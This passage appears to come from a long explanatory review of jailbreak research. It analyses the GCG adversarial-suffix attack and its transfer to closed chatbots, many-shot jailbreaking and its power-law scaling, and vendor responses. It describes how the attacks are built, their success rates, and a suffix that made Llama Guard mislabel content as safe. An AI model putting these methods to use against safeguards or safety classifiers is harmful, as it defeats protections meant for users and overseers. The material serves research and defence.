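Surprisingly, a single suffix optimized for 25 requests worked better on Llama 2 than a separate suffix for each request (88% against 56%). Optimizing for many requests may favor suffixes that weaken refusal in general, while a suffix for one request can lower the loss without leading to a real answer. Luck may also explain part of the gap, since the search is random and each figure for a shared suffix comes from one suffix.

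The success on new requests is less impressive than it sounds, because many requests in AdvBench are alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, counted 24 out of 520 that ask for bomb-making instructions. A practitioner interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) also said that many of the prompts differ only superficially. The 25 requests used to fit a suffix therefore probably include some that closely resemble many of the 100 new ones. *HarmBench* reports that a Google search could answer about half of a sample of AdvBench requests, so compliance would often give an attacker little new information. AdvBench is still the collection that researchers reuse most, according to Wan and colleagues.

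Later tests on Llama 2 found lower success rates. *HarmBench* reported a 31.8% success rate for GCG, using its own requests and a trained classifier as the judge, but found GCG the most effective attack on well-defended models such as Llama 2. Nguyen and colleagues ran the search for 250 steps instead of 500 and removed near-duplicate requests. They got 34% by phrase matching and 18% with a stricter judge. On Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, they got 74% and 28% by the same two measures.

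Wan and colleagues reported the lowest figure. One of them read the responses to all 520 requests and counted 4.2% as successes on Llama 2 and 5.0% on its successor, Llama 3. Stricter judging can't be the main reason for the gap between 84% and 4.2%, because phrase matching, the most lenient common method, accepted only about 6.5% of the same responses across the two models. The suffixes in this test must have been much weaker than the one from 2023. None of these studies repeated the original set-up exactly, so they don't refute the 84%, but they suggest that GCG's success depends heavily on how it is run.

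### An old search with one change

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) designed *AutoPrompt* to find out what language models had learned in pretraining, without further training, and not as an attack. They took models that fill in a missing word and searched for a few extra tokens that would make the model complete a film review with a positive or negative word that matched the review's sentiment. With the best tokens, "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally", RoBERTa classified 91.4% of reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand. So three years before GCG, there was already a method for finding nonsense that brings out an ability the model has but doesn't normally show.

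AutoPrompt's search was a variant of the one Wallace and colleagues used for their triggers in 2019. Like GCG, it uses the gradient to shortlist candidate swaps and then computes the actual loss for each. But AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and considers swaps only there, while GCG compares swaps from all positions.

In the cat example, suppose AutoPrompt had picked position 1. It could have tested only "please", with a loss of 5.8, and "river", with a loss of, say, 5.9. It would have kept "please" and made almost no progress, while GCG reached 4.9 by changing position 2. AutoPrompt wastes a step if the position it picks already holds a good token. At full size, a shortlist of 256 tokens gives AutoPrompt at most 256 different swaps per step, however many tests it runs, while GCG has 5,120 to choose from.

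Zou and colleagues called this a seemingly minor change and were surprised by how much it helped. They also acknowledged that little else was new. People writing jailbreaks by hand already asked models to begin by agreeing, and the attacks Carlini and colleagues tested also targeted the start of a response. Wallace and colleagues had optimized one trigger to work on many inputs, and even on two models at once. Using gradients to choose token swaps goes back to HotFlip, a 2017 method that made the swap with the best estimated effect without testing it first. Zou and colleagues credited their results to the careful combination of these parts.

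The parts were already available, and Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had combined them successfully because earlier researchers were mostly trying to fool text classifiers. An attack on a classifier is interesting only if the altered text still means the same thing to a person, so adding a string of junk wouldn't have proved much. With a chatbot, no addition to a harmful request makes a harmful answer acceptable, so the attacker can add anything. Models also had to become capable enough for their answers to be worth extracting.

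GCG combined known ideas with one useful change to the search and a better choice of problem. Its search was still far from the best possible. Zou and colleagues expected that their change would further improve ARCA, the stronger of the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues had tried. Later progress has come in much the same way. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents produced optimizers that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining known parts and tuning their settings.

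## The same suffixes tried on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude

GCG needs a model's weights, so outsiders could not run it directly on the chatbots of OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The researchers had not set out to attack those chatbots. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models* reports that they had broken an open model from Meta and were discussing the result when one of them, Zifan Wang, tried the attack on ChatGPT and, to the group's surprise, it worked. The paper by Zou and colleagues measures how often suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones.

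### Three suffixes and five closed models

The researchers ran the search three times, each with 25 harmful requests and 500 steps, and kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run. Two of the runs used Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B together and differed only in their random choices. The third added two sizes of Guanaco, for a total of four source models (the paper's introduction mentions only three). All four were based on LLaMA.

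The researchers added the suffixes, without further optimization, to 388 new requests and sent them to five closed models. Two were the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT. The third was PaLM-2, the Google model behind Bard. The paper gives examples for Bard itself but no success rate. The other two were Anthropic's Claude 2 and Claude Instant, a lighter model that the paper lists as Claude 1.

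The table gives success rates in percent. The first two rows are baselines. One uses the request alone, and the other adds an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", which is much the same opening that GCG optimizes for. The joined suffix is all three suffixes strung together. In the last row, a request counts as a success if any of the three suffixes or the joined one worked.

| Added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
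|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Joined suffix | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
| Any of the four | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of the requests without an attack, and with 13.1% when the prompt asked in plain English for an agreeable opening. The 34.5% for the better Vicuna suffix therefore overstates the search's contribution, though it is still more than twice the rate for the plain instruction. Neither baseline ever worked on the Claude models or PaLM-2, so every success there was due to the suffixes.

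With Guanaco added to the search, the success rate on Claude 1 rose from 2.6% to 37.6%, even though the Vicuna row reports the better of two suffixes. On GPT-4 the rate fell from 34.5% to 29.1%. The researchers built only one suffix with Guanaco, so it is hard to tell how much of either change came from the extra source models and how much from luck.

Joining the suffixes helped most on GPT-3.5. GPT-4 often failed to understand the longer string and asked the user what they meant.

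The 2.1% for Claude 2 amounts to 8 requests out of 388. Zou and colleagues correctly stressed that the suffixes got answers that Claude 2 otherwise never gave, but 8 requests are weak evidence that the attack transfers to that model.

The suffixes also worked on open models that had played no part in the search. Success was close to 100% on several, though ChatGLM-6B, a Chinese model, was noticeably harder to break. The result for Pythia-12B means little because that model nearly always complied with the plain instruction, without a suffix. Results for some of the other models are more informative because those models split text into different tokens than Vicuna does, which could have stopped the suffixes from working.

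### How the counting rules raise the figures

The last row has the highest figure for every model, partly because it allowed up to four attempts per request, while the baselines used only one prompt. A stricter comparison would also have tried four hand-written instructions.

The extra chances were worth less than they might seem on GPT-4. The table gives separate rates for three of the four suffixes, namely 34.5%, 29.1% and 24.2%. If their successes had been unrelated, these three alone would have worked on

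1 − (0.655 × 0.709 × 0.758) ≈ 65%

of the requests. The actual figure for all four was 46.9%, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Some requests were presumably easier than others, including those that GPT-4 answered without any suffix.

A second counting rule raises PaLM-2's figures. For the ChatGPT and Claude models, the researchers set the temperature to zero and took one response to each prompt. PaLM-2 gave harmful answers more often at its default temperature of 0.9, so they used that setting and counted a success if any of eight responses to a prompt complied. With the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix, 36.1% of requests produced at least one harmful response. The share of all responses that were harmful could be anywhere from 4.5%, if each of those requests produced exactly one, to 36.1%, if all eight complied every time. The paper doesn't give enough detail to say where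 in that range it falls. In the last row, a request counted as a success if any of up to 32 PaLM-2 responses complied.

The rule alone doesn't explain PaLM-2's vulnerability, though. If the bare requests also got eight tries each, PaLM-2 refused all of the roughly 3,100 attempts.

Some figures in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. One passage reports 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 with suffixes built on the two Vicuna models alone. The introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two GPT models together. The text's figures for PaLM-2 and Claude 2 match the table's last row, so the other figures probably come from an earlier count of the same kind. The table is the safer source because it includes the researchers' counting method.

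Zou and colleagues also tried adding some manual help. One of them spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests then worked. They also got at least one answer from Claude 2 by putting a hand-written word game before the request and the suffix. A real attacker can do the same, so these results matter for security, but they are not evidence of automatic transfer.

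### Why a longer search can transfer less well

On the source models, Vicuna and Guanaco, a suffix with a lower loss is generally a better jailbreak. The researchers tested suffixes from different stages of the run on the closed models to see whether the same was true there. In the first half of the run, the loss fell steeply and the success rate on the closed models rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and that success rate began to fall.

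Zou and colleagues read this as a sign of overfitting, in which a search adapts to peculiarities of the cases it works on and does worse on new ones. Early in the run, the most useful swaps probably exploit weaknesses that many models share. Once those swaps run out, the search can still lower the loss a little by exploiting quirks of Vicuna and Guanaco, but this may spoil part of the suffix that worked on GPT-4.

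An attacker can't detect this from the loss, because the search computes it only on the source models. To know when to stop, the attacker has to test suffixes on another model during the search. The suffixes in the table were those with the lowest loss after 500 steps, so a shorter run might have given higher success rates on some models. The table would then understate what GCG could do, whereas the counting rules overstate it, so the table is a poor guide to the most that GCG could have achieved in 2023.

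Transfer also depended on which models were used to build the suffixes. Of the settings compared, suffixes built on LLaMA models trained on Claude's answers transferred best on average.

### What the companies did about it

Zou and colleagues told OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta about the attack before they published it. Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times on 27 July that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had heard about it earlier that week. The researchers published their code and some of the suffixes but withheld others. They argued that any dedicated team could have found the method, and that publishing it would do little immediate harm because hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread online.

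None of the three companies disputed the results in their press statements. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Metz that there was "more work to be done". He told WIRED that the company was trying to strengthen the model's own guardrails and looking into additional layers of defence. Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokeswoman, said the company was working on spotting unusual patterns of activity and on a quick, general way to fix newly discovered weaknesses. Elijah Lawal, Google's spokesman, said that the problem affected language models in general and that Bard already had important guardrails, which Google would keep improving.

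Willison (2023), a software developer, reported in the blog entry *27th July 2023* that one of the published suffixes still worked on ChatGPT the day the paper came out. The following week, WIRED reported that all three companies had blocked the attacks printed in the paper. But Zico Kolter, one of the six researchers, sent the magazine new suffixes that worked on ChatGPT and Bard, and said the group had thousands more.

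In a talk that December, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) said he didn't think the companies had blocked anything except the exact string that had appeared in the press, which people were probably pasting into the chatbots in large numbers. The companies had not confirmed this. He began by asking GPT-3.5 for a tutorial on hot-wiring a car, and it refused. He then added a suffix, warning the audience that it worked only about half the time, and got the tutorial on the first attempt, along with a reminder that hot-wiring cars is illegal. He said GPT-4 was harder to break but could still be broken.

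Two other changes seem to have done more than block a string. Claude 1 had become much more robust, although Kolter's group could still break it with some manual work. Kolter believed that Anthropic had added whatever protected Claude 2 to it. About two months before the talk, the attacks had also stopped working on ChatGPT for a while. It would start to answer, then stop and refuse. Kolter guessed that OpenAI had added a second model to check the answers and then removed it because it got in the way of ordinary use.

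In late 2023, companies could easily block a particular suffix, but new ones were easy to make. The companies may not have tried hard to stop the whole class of attack. Kolter thought a jailbroken chatbot did too little damage at the time for them to bother.

### Who was surprised, and by what

Few researchers were surprised that the attack worked on open models. Kolter said in his talk that adversarial attacks could be expected to succeed when the attacker has all of a model's weights, but he was astonished by how well the suffixes transferred without any adaptation. Armando Solar-Lezama, a computer scientist at MIT, told WIRED that language models were bound to have this weakness because so many other machine learning models did. But he found it "extremely surprising" that an attack developed on an open model worked so well on several companies' private ones. He suspected that the models'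 shared training data explained it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier also thought transfer was the bigger finding. In *Automatically Finding Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier (2023) worried that people would use it to argue against releasing open models. He called that a terrible argument, because people learn to protect closed systems by studying open ones. A few days later, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation where Zou and Wang worked, made roughly the argument he had worried about. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #17* said that one open model could endanger many other systems, and criticised Meta for releasing LLaMA 2. The experiment gave both sides some support, because the attack needed open weights, and outside researchers would have had a much harder time finding the weakness without them.

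Some reactions overstated the results. Claude 2, one of the leading chatbots, had refused 380 of the 388 requests under every suffix tried. Yet the newsletter said that the suffixes made any model's controls fail and described safety controls as almost useless against the attack. Metz wrote that anyone could now get nearly unlimited harmful information from any of the leading chatbots.

Somesh Jha, a security researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Google, told Metz that the paper was "a game changer" and might force the industry to rethink how it builds guardrails. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, told WIRED that bad actors would inevitably get hold of AI. He hoped that safety researchers would focus less on aligning models and more on protecting systems, such as social networks, that people might use AI to attack.

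Kolter said that whether anyone should care depends on what the model is for. Instructions for hot-wiring a car are easy to find online. But developers were beginning to put language models inside larger systems, where they read web pages and other text from strangers, and an attacker could hide a suffix in that text. His example was Llama Guard, a model Meta had just released to judge whether a conversation is safe. His group ran GCG on it the same day and found a string that made it label anything before the string as safe.

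### The argument from ten years of image attacks

On the web page for their paper, Zou and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether companies could ever fully patch this behaviour, and that the nature of deep learning might make such attacks inevitable. They based this mainly on the ten years that researchers had spent trying to protect image classifiers. Those researchers developed defences, but almost nobody uses the best ones because they take a lot of computation, make the classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and usually protect against only a narrow kind of attack.

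The paper also cites a theoretical argument that Wolf and colleagues made earlier in 2023, that any training that makes a bad behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring it out. Zou and colleagues said only that their results were consistent with this argument. Schneier was more definite, and didn't think anyone would ever fully secure language models against this kind of attack.

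The transfer experiment is too small to support such a broad conclusion. It tested three suffixes from one family of source models on five closed models, at a single point in 2023. The newer models were also harder to break than the older ones. The attacks succeeded far less often on Claude 2 than on Claude 1, and much less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 when success with any of the suffixes counted. Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this was some evidence against the idea that attacks will keep beating every aligned model.

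"Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models" gives two reasons for caution in comparing the models. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, which may have made GPT-3.5 an unusually easy target. Anthropic's chat website also seemed to filter prompts before they reached Claude, so the filter may account for some of Claude's apparent robustness. Both points are reasonable, but if GPT-3.5 was easy to break because Vicuna was partly a copy of it, the most impressive figure in the table is weaker evidence about language models in general.

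The low transfer rate also does not prove that Claude 2 was robust. A suffix built on Vicuna is a weak test of a model that may differ from Vicuna in many ways. Kolter reasoned that if a person could break Claude with a bit of manual work, a good enough search should be able to as well.

A suffix full of junk is easy to spot, unlike a faint change to an image. But Zou and colleagues noted that detectors had failed for images too, because attackers learned to fool the detector and the classifier together. Kolter saw some hope in the readable phrases that kept turning up in his group's suffixes. He took them as a sign that only a small share of possible suffixes may work, which would leave developers with less to defend against.

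Zou and colleagues left for later work whether training a model on adversarial suffixes would make it robust without making it less capable. They also left open whether more of the usual safety training might already solve part of the problem, as the attack's lower success rates on GPT-4 and Claude 2 could suggest.

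## April 2024: hundreds of examples in one prompt, and a power law

Claude 2 refused nearly every request when Zou and colleagues tried their suffixes on it. In April 2024, *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reported that a much simpler attack worked on it. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, Claude's developer. They found that Claude was more likely to comply with a harmful request when more examples of compliance came before it in the prompt. The attack uses ordinary text and doesn't require gradients, and its strength grows predictably with the number of examples.

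### From a few examples to hundreds

The prompt contains a made-up conversation in which a user asks a series of questions that a chatbot would normally refuse, and an assistant answers them all. The attacker supplies both sides, so none of the answers come from the target model. The attacker's real request comes at the end of the prompt.

In one of the paper's tests, the prompt contained examples of an assistant replying with insults to harmless questions, such as whether it knew anything about Cantonese opera. Claude 2.0 normally answers such questions politely, but after enough examples it insulted the user too.

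Other researchers had already tried this with short prompts. In May 2023, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) described "few-shot hacking" in *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*. The examples in these prompts mislead a model about its task, for instance by labelling a kind sentence as negative and a cruel one as positive. That October, in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) used examples to get models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. They made the examples by running GCG, the suffix attack, on Vicuna to get harmful answers to 20 requests from AdvBench.

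Wei, Wang and colleagues reported in a May 2024 revision of their paper that GPT-4 answered 1% of AdvBench requests after 5 examples, 46% after 10 and 81% after 20. AdvBench's near-duplicates may have raised these figures, since some examples probably resembled the test requests. On HarmBench, GPT-4 answered 11% of requests without an attack and 65% with 20 examples. They couldn't use as many examples with the smaller open models they tested, because a context window of 4,096 tokens held at most 15.

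That limit was typical at the time. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a blog post about the research, puts the usual context window at the start of 2023 at about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models accepted a million tokens or more, the length of several long novels, and Anil and colleagues mention 10 million. Their own longest prompts had a few hundred examples and nearly 70,000 tokens, or roughly 300 tokens per example. Only about 13 examples of that length would have fit in 4,000 tokens.

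Longer context windows let people give a model whole books or large collections of code. Anil and colleagues call this change a "seemingly innocuous update" and present it as a warning to developers, who may not think to retest a product when they add a useful feature.

### Results on Claude 2.0 and four other models

For the main test, a model that had not been trained to refuse requests wrote harmful questions in four categories, along with answers to serve as examples. The researchers then asked Claude 2.0 new questions from the same categories. A second copy of Claude 2.0, given about a dozen labelled examples, classified each response as a refusal or not. It was right about 98% of the time on 2,000 responses that people had labelled.

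The table gives the percentage of harmful responses.

| Examples in the prompt | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 0.0 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

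Anil and colleagues say that the attack doesn't work at all with 5 examples and works consistently with 256. The first claim fits the table well. A developer who tested Claude 2.0 with 8 examples or fewer would have concluded that it resisted the attack. "Consistently" is too strong, since with 205 examples Claude still refused most of the violent or hateful requests and more than a quarter of the deceptive ones.

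The researchers also report that the attack's success rate had not levelled off even in prompts of nearly 70,000 tokens. This is clear for three of the categories, but the rate for discrimination may have been close to its limit. It rose by 31 points between 64 and 128 examples but by only 3 points between 128 and 205.

Some behaviours took far fewer examples. Claude 2.0 insulted users more than half the time after about 8 examples and more than 90% of the time after 256.

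To compare models from different companies, the researchers gave Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, a small open model, yes-or-no questions from a personality test for traits such as psychopathy. They left out Google's models because those didn't provide the token probabilities they needed. With about 128 examples in the prompt, all five models gave the psychopathic answer nearly every time. But a "yes" to such a question doesn't help anyone do harm, and the paper's evidence that the attack can extract harmful instructions comes from Claude 2.0 alone. Earlier results on GPT-4 from Wei, Wang and colleagues make it likely that other companies' models had the same problem.

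Another part of the team repeated the attack with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench, using GPT-4 as the judge. With 128 examples, Claude 2.0 complied with 31% of the requests. The most successful attack HarmBench had tried on Claude 2.0 was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, and it succeeded 2% of the time. Many-shot jailbreaking reached about 40% when its examples borrowed wording from other jailbreaks. The repeat is a useful check on the code and the choice of requests, but it isn't independent confirmation because the same team ran it.

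An attacker who lacks the information they want can't write examples that contain it, so Anil and colleagues tried examples on other topics. When the final request was about deception, examples only about discrimination failed, but a mix of examples from all the other categories worked about as well as examples about deception. For most other categories, leaving out the topic of the final request weakened the attack, though it still improved with more examples. The researchers suggest that a long and varied enough set of examples might work as a universal jailbreak.

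### A formula for the attack

Success rates are of little use for short prompts, because a model that is slowly becoming easier to break may still refuse every time. The researchers therefore also measured the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers, which can fall steadily while the success rate stays at zero. They took answers written in advance, computed how likely the model was to give each one after n examples, and averaged the results over many questions.

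In all three kinds of test, it followed the same formula:

expected negative log-likelihood = C·n^(−α) + K

- n is the number of shots, meaning examples in the prompt.
- C is the offset, which sets how high the curve starts. With one example, the value is C + K.
- α (alpha) is the exponent, which sets how quickly the curve falls. Each time n doubles, the part of the value above K shrinks by a factor of 2^α.
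- K is the floor. The curve gets closer and closer to it but never goes below it, however many examples the attacker adds.

This kind of relationship is called a power law. If K is zero and both axes of a graph use logarithmic scales, the curve becomes a straight line with slope −α, so a researcher can measure it on short prompts and extend the line to longer ones. If K is above zero, the line gradually flattens.

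The formula doesn't work for a prompt with no examples, because it gives an infinite value when n is zero. In an appendix, Anil and colleagues propose replacing n with 1 + n/n₀, where n₀ is another number fitted to the data. This version matched the results for short prompts better on the psychopathy questions, though they point out that an extra adjustable number may simply make a curve easier to fit.

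Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, and that the attack counts as successful when the negative log-likelihood falls to 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37%. An exponent of 0.5 means dividing by the square root of n, so the attacker needs

8 / √n = 1, which gives n = 64

The table shows what happens to the negative log-likelihood if one of the three numbers changes.

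| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5, K = 0 | C doubled to 16 | α halved to 0.25 | K raised to 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 9.2 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3.2 |
| 64 | 1 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.2 |
| 256 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 4,096 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.33 |

Doubling C raises the number of examples the attacker needs from 64 to 256. Halving α instead raises it from 64 to 4,096, because halving the exponent squares the number of examples. With a floor of 1.2, or any other floor above 1, the value never falls to 1.

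At 300 tokens per example, 64 examples take up about 19,000 tokens, 256 take up 77,000 and 4,096 take up 1.2 million. None of these prompts would have fitted into a typical context window in early 2023, but any of them would fit into a window of 10 million tokens. Raising C makes the attack longer and more expensive, but a larger context window may remove that protection. To stop the attack at every length, a developer has to bring α close to zero or raise K above the level at which the attack succeeds. The training that Anil and colleagues tried mainly raised C. They also found that the model's performance on harmless tasks followed the same kind of curve, so lowering α might make the model worse at learning from examples in general.

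### What moves the curve

A developer might try to detect the attack by looking for the labels that mark the speakers in the made-up conversation. The researchers changed these labels in several ways, such as translating them into another language, and measured the effect on the insult test. The power law's offset changed, but its exponent hardly did. If anything, the new labels made the attack more effective, possibly because the model's safety training had included few conversations in that format.

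"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also combined its attack with two older ones. One, from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, makes the model begin its answer by agreeing. Adding it raised the success rate at every prompt length tested, so an attacker could use fewer examples.

The other was an adversarial suffix, which they built with GCG using the same settings as Zou and colleagues. They added it to every example and to the final request. The suffix made harmful answers much more likely when the prompt had no examples, but it had much less effect in longer prompts. The researchers suspected that it worked only at a certain position in the prompt. They then optimized a suffix on a prompt that already had 10 examples and added it only to the final request. This suffix's effect didn't depend strongly on the number of examples. The two attacks can therefore work together, but pasting an existing suffix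 into a long prompt isn't enough.

When the researchers fitted the formula to models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, larger models had larger exponents, so it took fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. In the invented example, a model with an exponent of 0.25 needs 4,096 examples and one with an exponent of 0.5 needs 64. The result for the Claude models supports Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's argument about size more strongly than their own comparison of GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, because models from one family are likely to have fewer other differences.

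The pattern may not hold for every task or model family, though. The same paper's appendix describes an older family of Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. On two harmless sets of questions, one about common misconceptions and one of school mathematics problems, a formula in which model size changed only the floor and not the exponent fitted the results well. That formula didn't fit the psychopathy questions. The first version of the paper said the attack "tends to be more effective on larger models", and the later conference version changed "tends to be" to "is often".

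### A likely answer and a successful attack

The formula predicts how likely a model is to give particular answers, not how often it complies. For a yes-or-no question the two are nearly the same, because there are only two possible answers. But a model can comply with a request for instructions in many wordings, and the formula covers only the one the researchers wrote in advance.

In the four harmful categories, the negative log-likelihood for Claude 2.0 stayed between roughly 400 and 560 in prompts of up to 64 examples. Even a value of 400 corresponds to a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. Yet with 64 examples, Claude gave harmful responses to between 14% and 37% of requests. The invented example's threshold of 1 would therefore make no sense for long answers, and researchers have to find by experiment what value corresponds to a successful attack on each task.

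Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model, and report that fine-tuning can flatten the curve. They describe the likelihood of a chosen answer as a proxy for success, but their results show that this proxy can mislead in comparisons between tasks. In one version of the attack, with made-up speaker labels, the curve for harmful instructions fell faster than the curve for insults and ended at a lower value per token, which should mean that the attack worked better for harmful instructions. Yet after 48 examples, two judge models rated only 1% of the responses to harmful requests as inappropriate, compared with 54% and 73% in the insult test.

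Success rates don't always rise with the number of examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. The success rate often peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length. When they filled prompts of the same length with different numbers of examples, the length mattered more than the number. Examples from many topics had no consistent advantage over examples from one topic. Harmless questions and answers often worked as well as harmful ones, and on the Llama models they worked better. Meaningless filler text could also weaken refusals.

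If this is right, some of the effect that Anil and colleagues measured may come from the length of the prompt and not from what the examples teach the model. But the two experiments were quite different. Kim and colleagues began most of their prompts with an instruction meant to make the model misbehave. With a neutral instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt was close to its maximum length. Meta had also trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks, which may have made harmful examples less effective than harmless ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, without this training, became easier to break with harmful examples but not with harmless ones, as Anil and colleagues would have expected.

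In Anil and colleagues' topic test, examples about discrimination failed on deception requests while more varied examples worked, which is also hard to explain by prompt length alone. The power law is therefore good evidence about the models and answers it was fitted to, but it doesn't guarantee that a longer prompt will break a newer model more often.

The basic attack required the programming interface that companies offer to software developers, because ChatGPT and Claude's website didn't let users insert a made-up conversation history. The models in the original tests all date from 2023, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments exactly because most of the models, data and code are private.

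### Why Anthropic published the attack

Anthropic published its findings on 2 April 2024. It had already shared the details in confidence with academic researchers and competing AI companies, and had met with many language model developers to explain the attack and the defences it had tried. Unlike Zou and colleagues, Anthropic was reporting a weakness in its own product as well as in its competitors'.

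Anthropic said it made the attack public partly to get more researchers working on a fix, because the problem had proved hard to solve. It already had some defences running on its own systems. It also thought that others would probably discover the attack soon, since the attack was simple and short versions of it were already in the literature.

The company also argued that the timing was good. It didn't think the models of early 2024 could cause truly catastrophic harm, but future models might, so it wanted to deal with jailbreaks before then. Anil and colleagues accepted that malicious users could easily adopt the method, but judged that the benefits of publishing outweighed this risk for the time being.

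## Why more examples weaken refusal

Anil and colleagues think many-shot jailbreaking is ordinary in-context learning. A model shown enough pairs like "chien: dog" will translate the next word, and they think a model shown hundreds of answered harmful requests answers the next one by the same process. If they are right, developers may find it hard to stop the attack without also making the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

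### The same curve on harmless questions

"Many-shot Jailbreaking" tested this idea by giving six sets of harmless questions, including logic puzzles and trivia, to the base model from which Anthropic made Claude 2.0. On all six, the negative log-likelihood of the expected answer fell along a power law as the number of examples rose. The curves for different categories of harmful requests had similar exponents, even though requests about deception have little in common with requests about illegal goods.

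The team also replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" in ordinary conversations with unrelated words, such as "banana" and "orange", and examined the model's internal activations. Over the first few exchanges, the activations at these words came to resemble those at the real labels. The model was inferring from context who was speaking, which helps explain why changing the labels did so little to stop the attack. This is direct evidence of in-context learning only for the format of the conversation.

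The matching curves are weaker evidence than they look. The harmless questions went to a base model, while the harmful requests went to models with safety training. Earlier research cited in the paper also found that a model's prediction error falls along a power law as the model processes more of an ordinary text. One model wrote all the harmful answers, both in the examples and at the end of the prompt, so each example also gave the target model information about that model's style. The target's prediction error could fall because it had learned the style, even if it was no more likely to comply.

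### A model simple enough to work out by hand

An appendix to the paper uses a drastically simplified network with one important attention head to show how a power law could arise inside a language model. An attention head carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. It gives each earlier token a weight and takes a weighted average of the information at those tokens.

Suppose the prompt is "banana → yellow, grass → green, blood → red, sky →". The simplified network handles it in three stages:

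1. The early layers collect the useful information about each example at its last token, such as "yellow".
2. In a middle layer, the attention head gives the last token of every example the same weight and averages the information.
3. The later layers combine this average with the final question and produce an answer. Nothing else about the examples reaches them.

Call the information from the first example v₁, from the second v₂, and so on. The head's output after n examples is

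hₙ = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

Each example differs somewhat from the typical one, v. With more examples these differences tend to cancel, and the variance of the average is the variance of a single example divided by n. Now let f(h) be the probability of the answer the attacker wants when the head's output is h. Close to v, f is nearly a straight line with a slight bend. The straight part has no effect on average, because outputs above v cancel those below it. The bend has an effect proportional to the variance, so

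average of f(hₙ) ≈ f(v) + c/n

where c depends on the bend and on how much the examples vary. This is a power law with an exponent of 1. If f(v) is 0.9 and c is −0.8, the probability is 0.7 with 4 examples, 0.8 with 8 and 0.85 with 16. Each doubling halves the remaining distance to 0.9. The negative log-likelihood approaches its own limit at the same rate, provided f(v) isn't zero.

The appendix gives a second possible source for the same curve. Attention heads also give some weight to a special token at the start of the text. If that token gets as much weight as each of the n examples, its share is 1/(n + 1), so its influence fades at nearly the same rate.

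The simplest case is a circuit called an induction head, which finds earlier occurrences of the current token and copies whatever followed them. This is enough to continue a sequence like "a a a a".

The calculation shows that averaging over examples can produce a power law, but it gives every model an exponent of 1, whereas larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents. It also doesn't require examples to help the attacker, because if c is positive, the probability falls towards its limit as examples accumulate. Anil and colleagues left it to future work to test whether real models use either mechanism.

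### Examples as evidence about who is speaking

Another account treats each example as evidence about what kind of writer produced the text. A base model learns from text by many kinds of writers, so it has to infer which kind it is continuing to predict the next word well. Safety training might make a harmful character very unlikely at the start of a conversation without removing it, and examples of that character's behaviour would then make it likely again.

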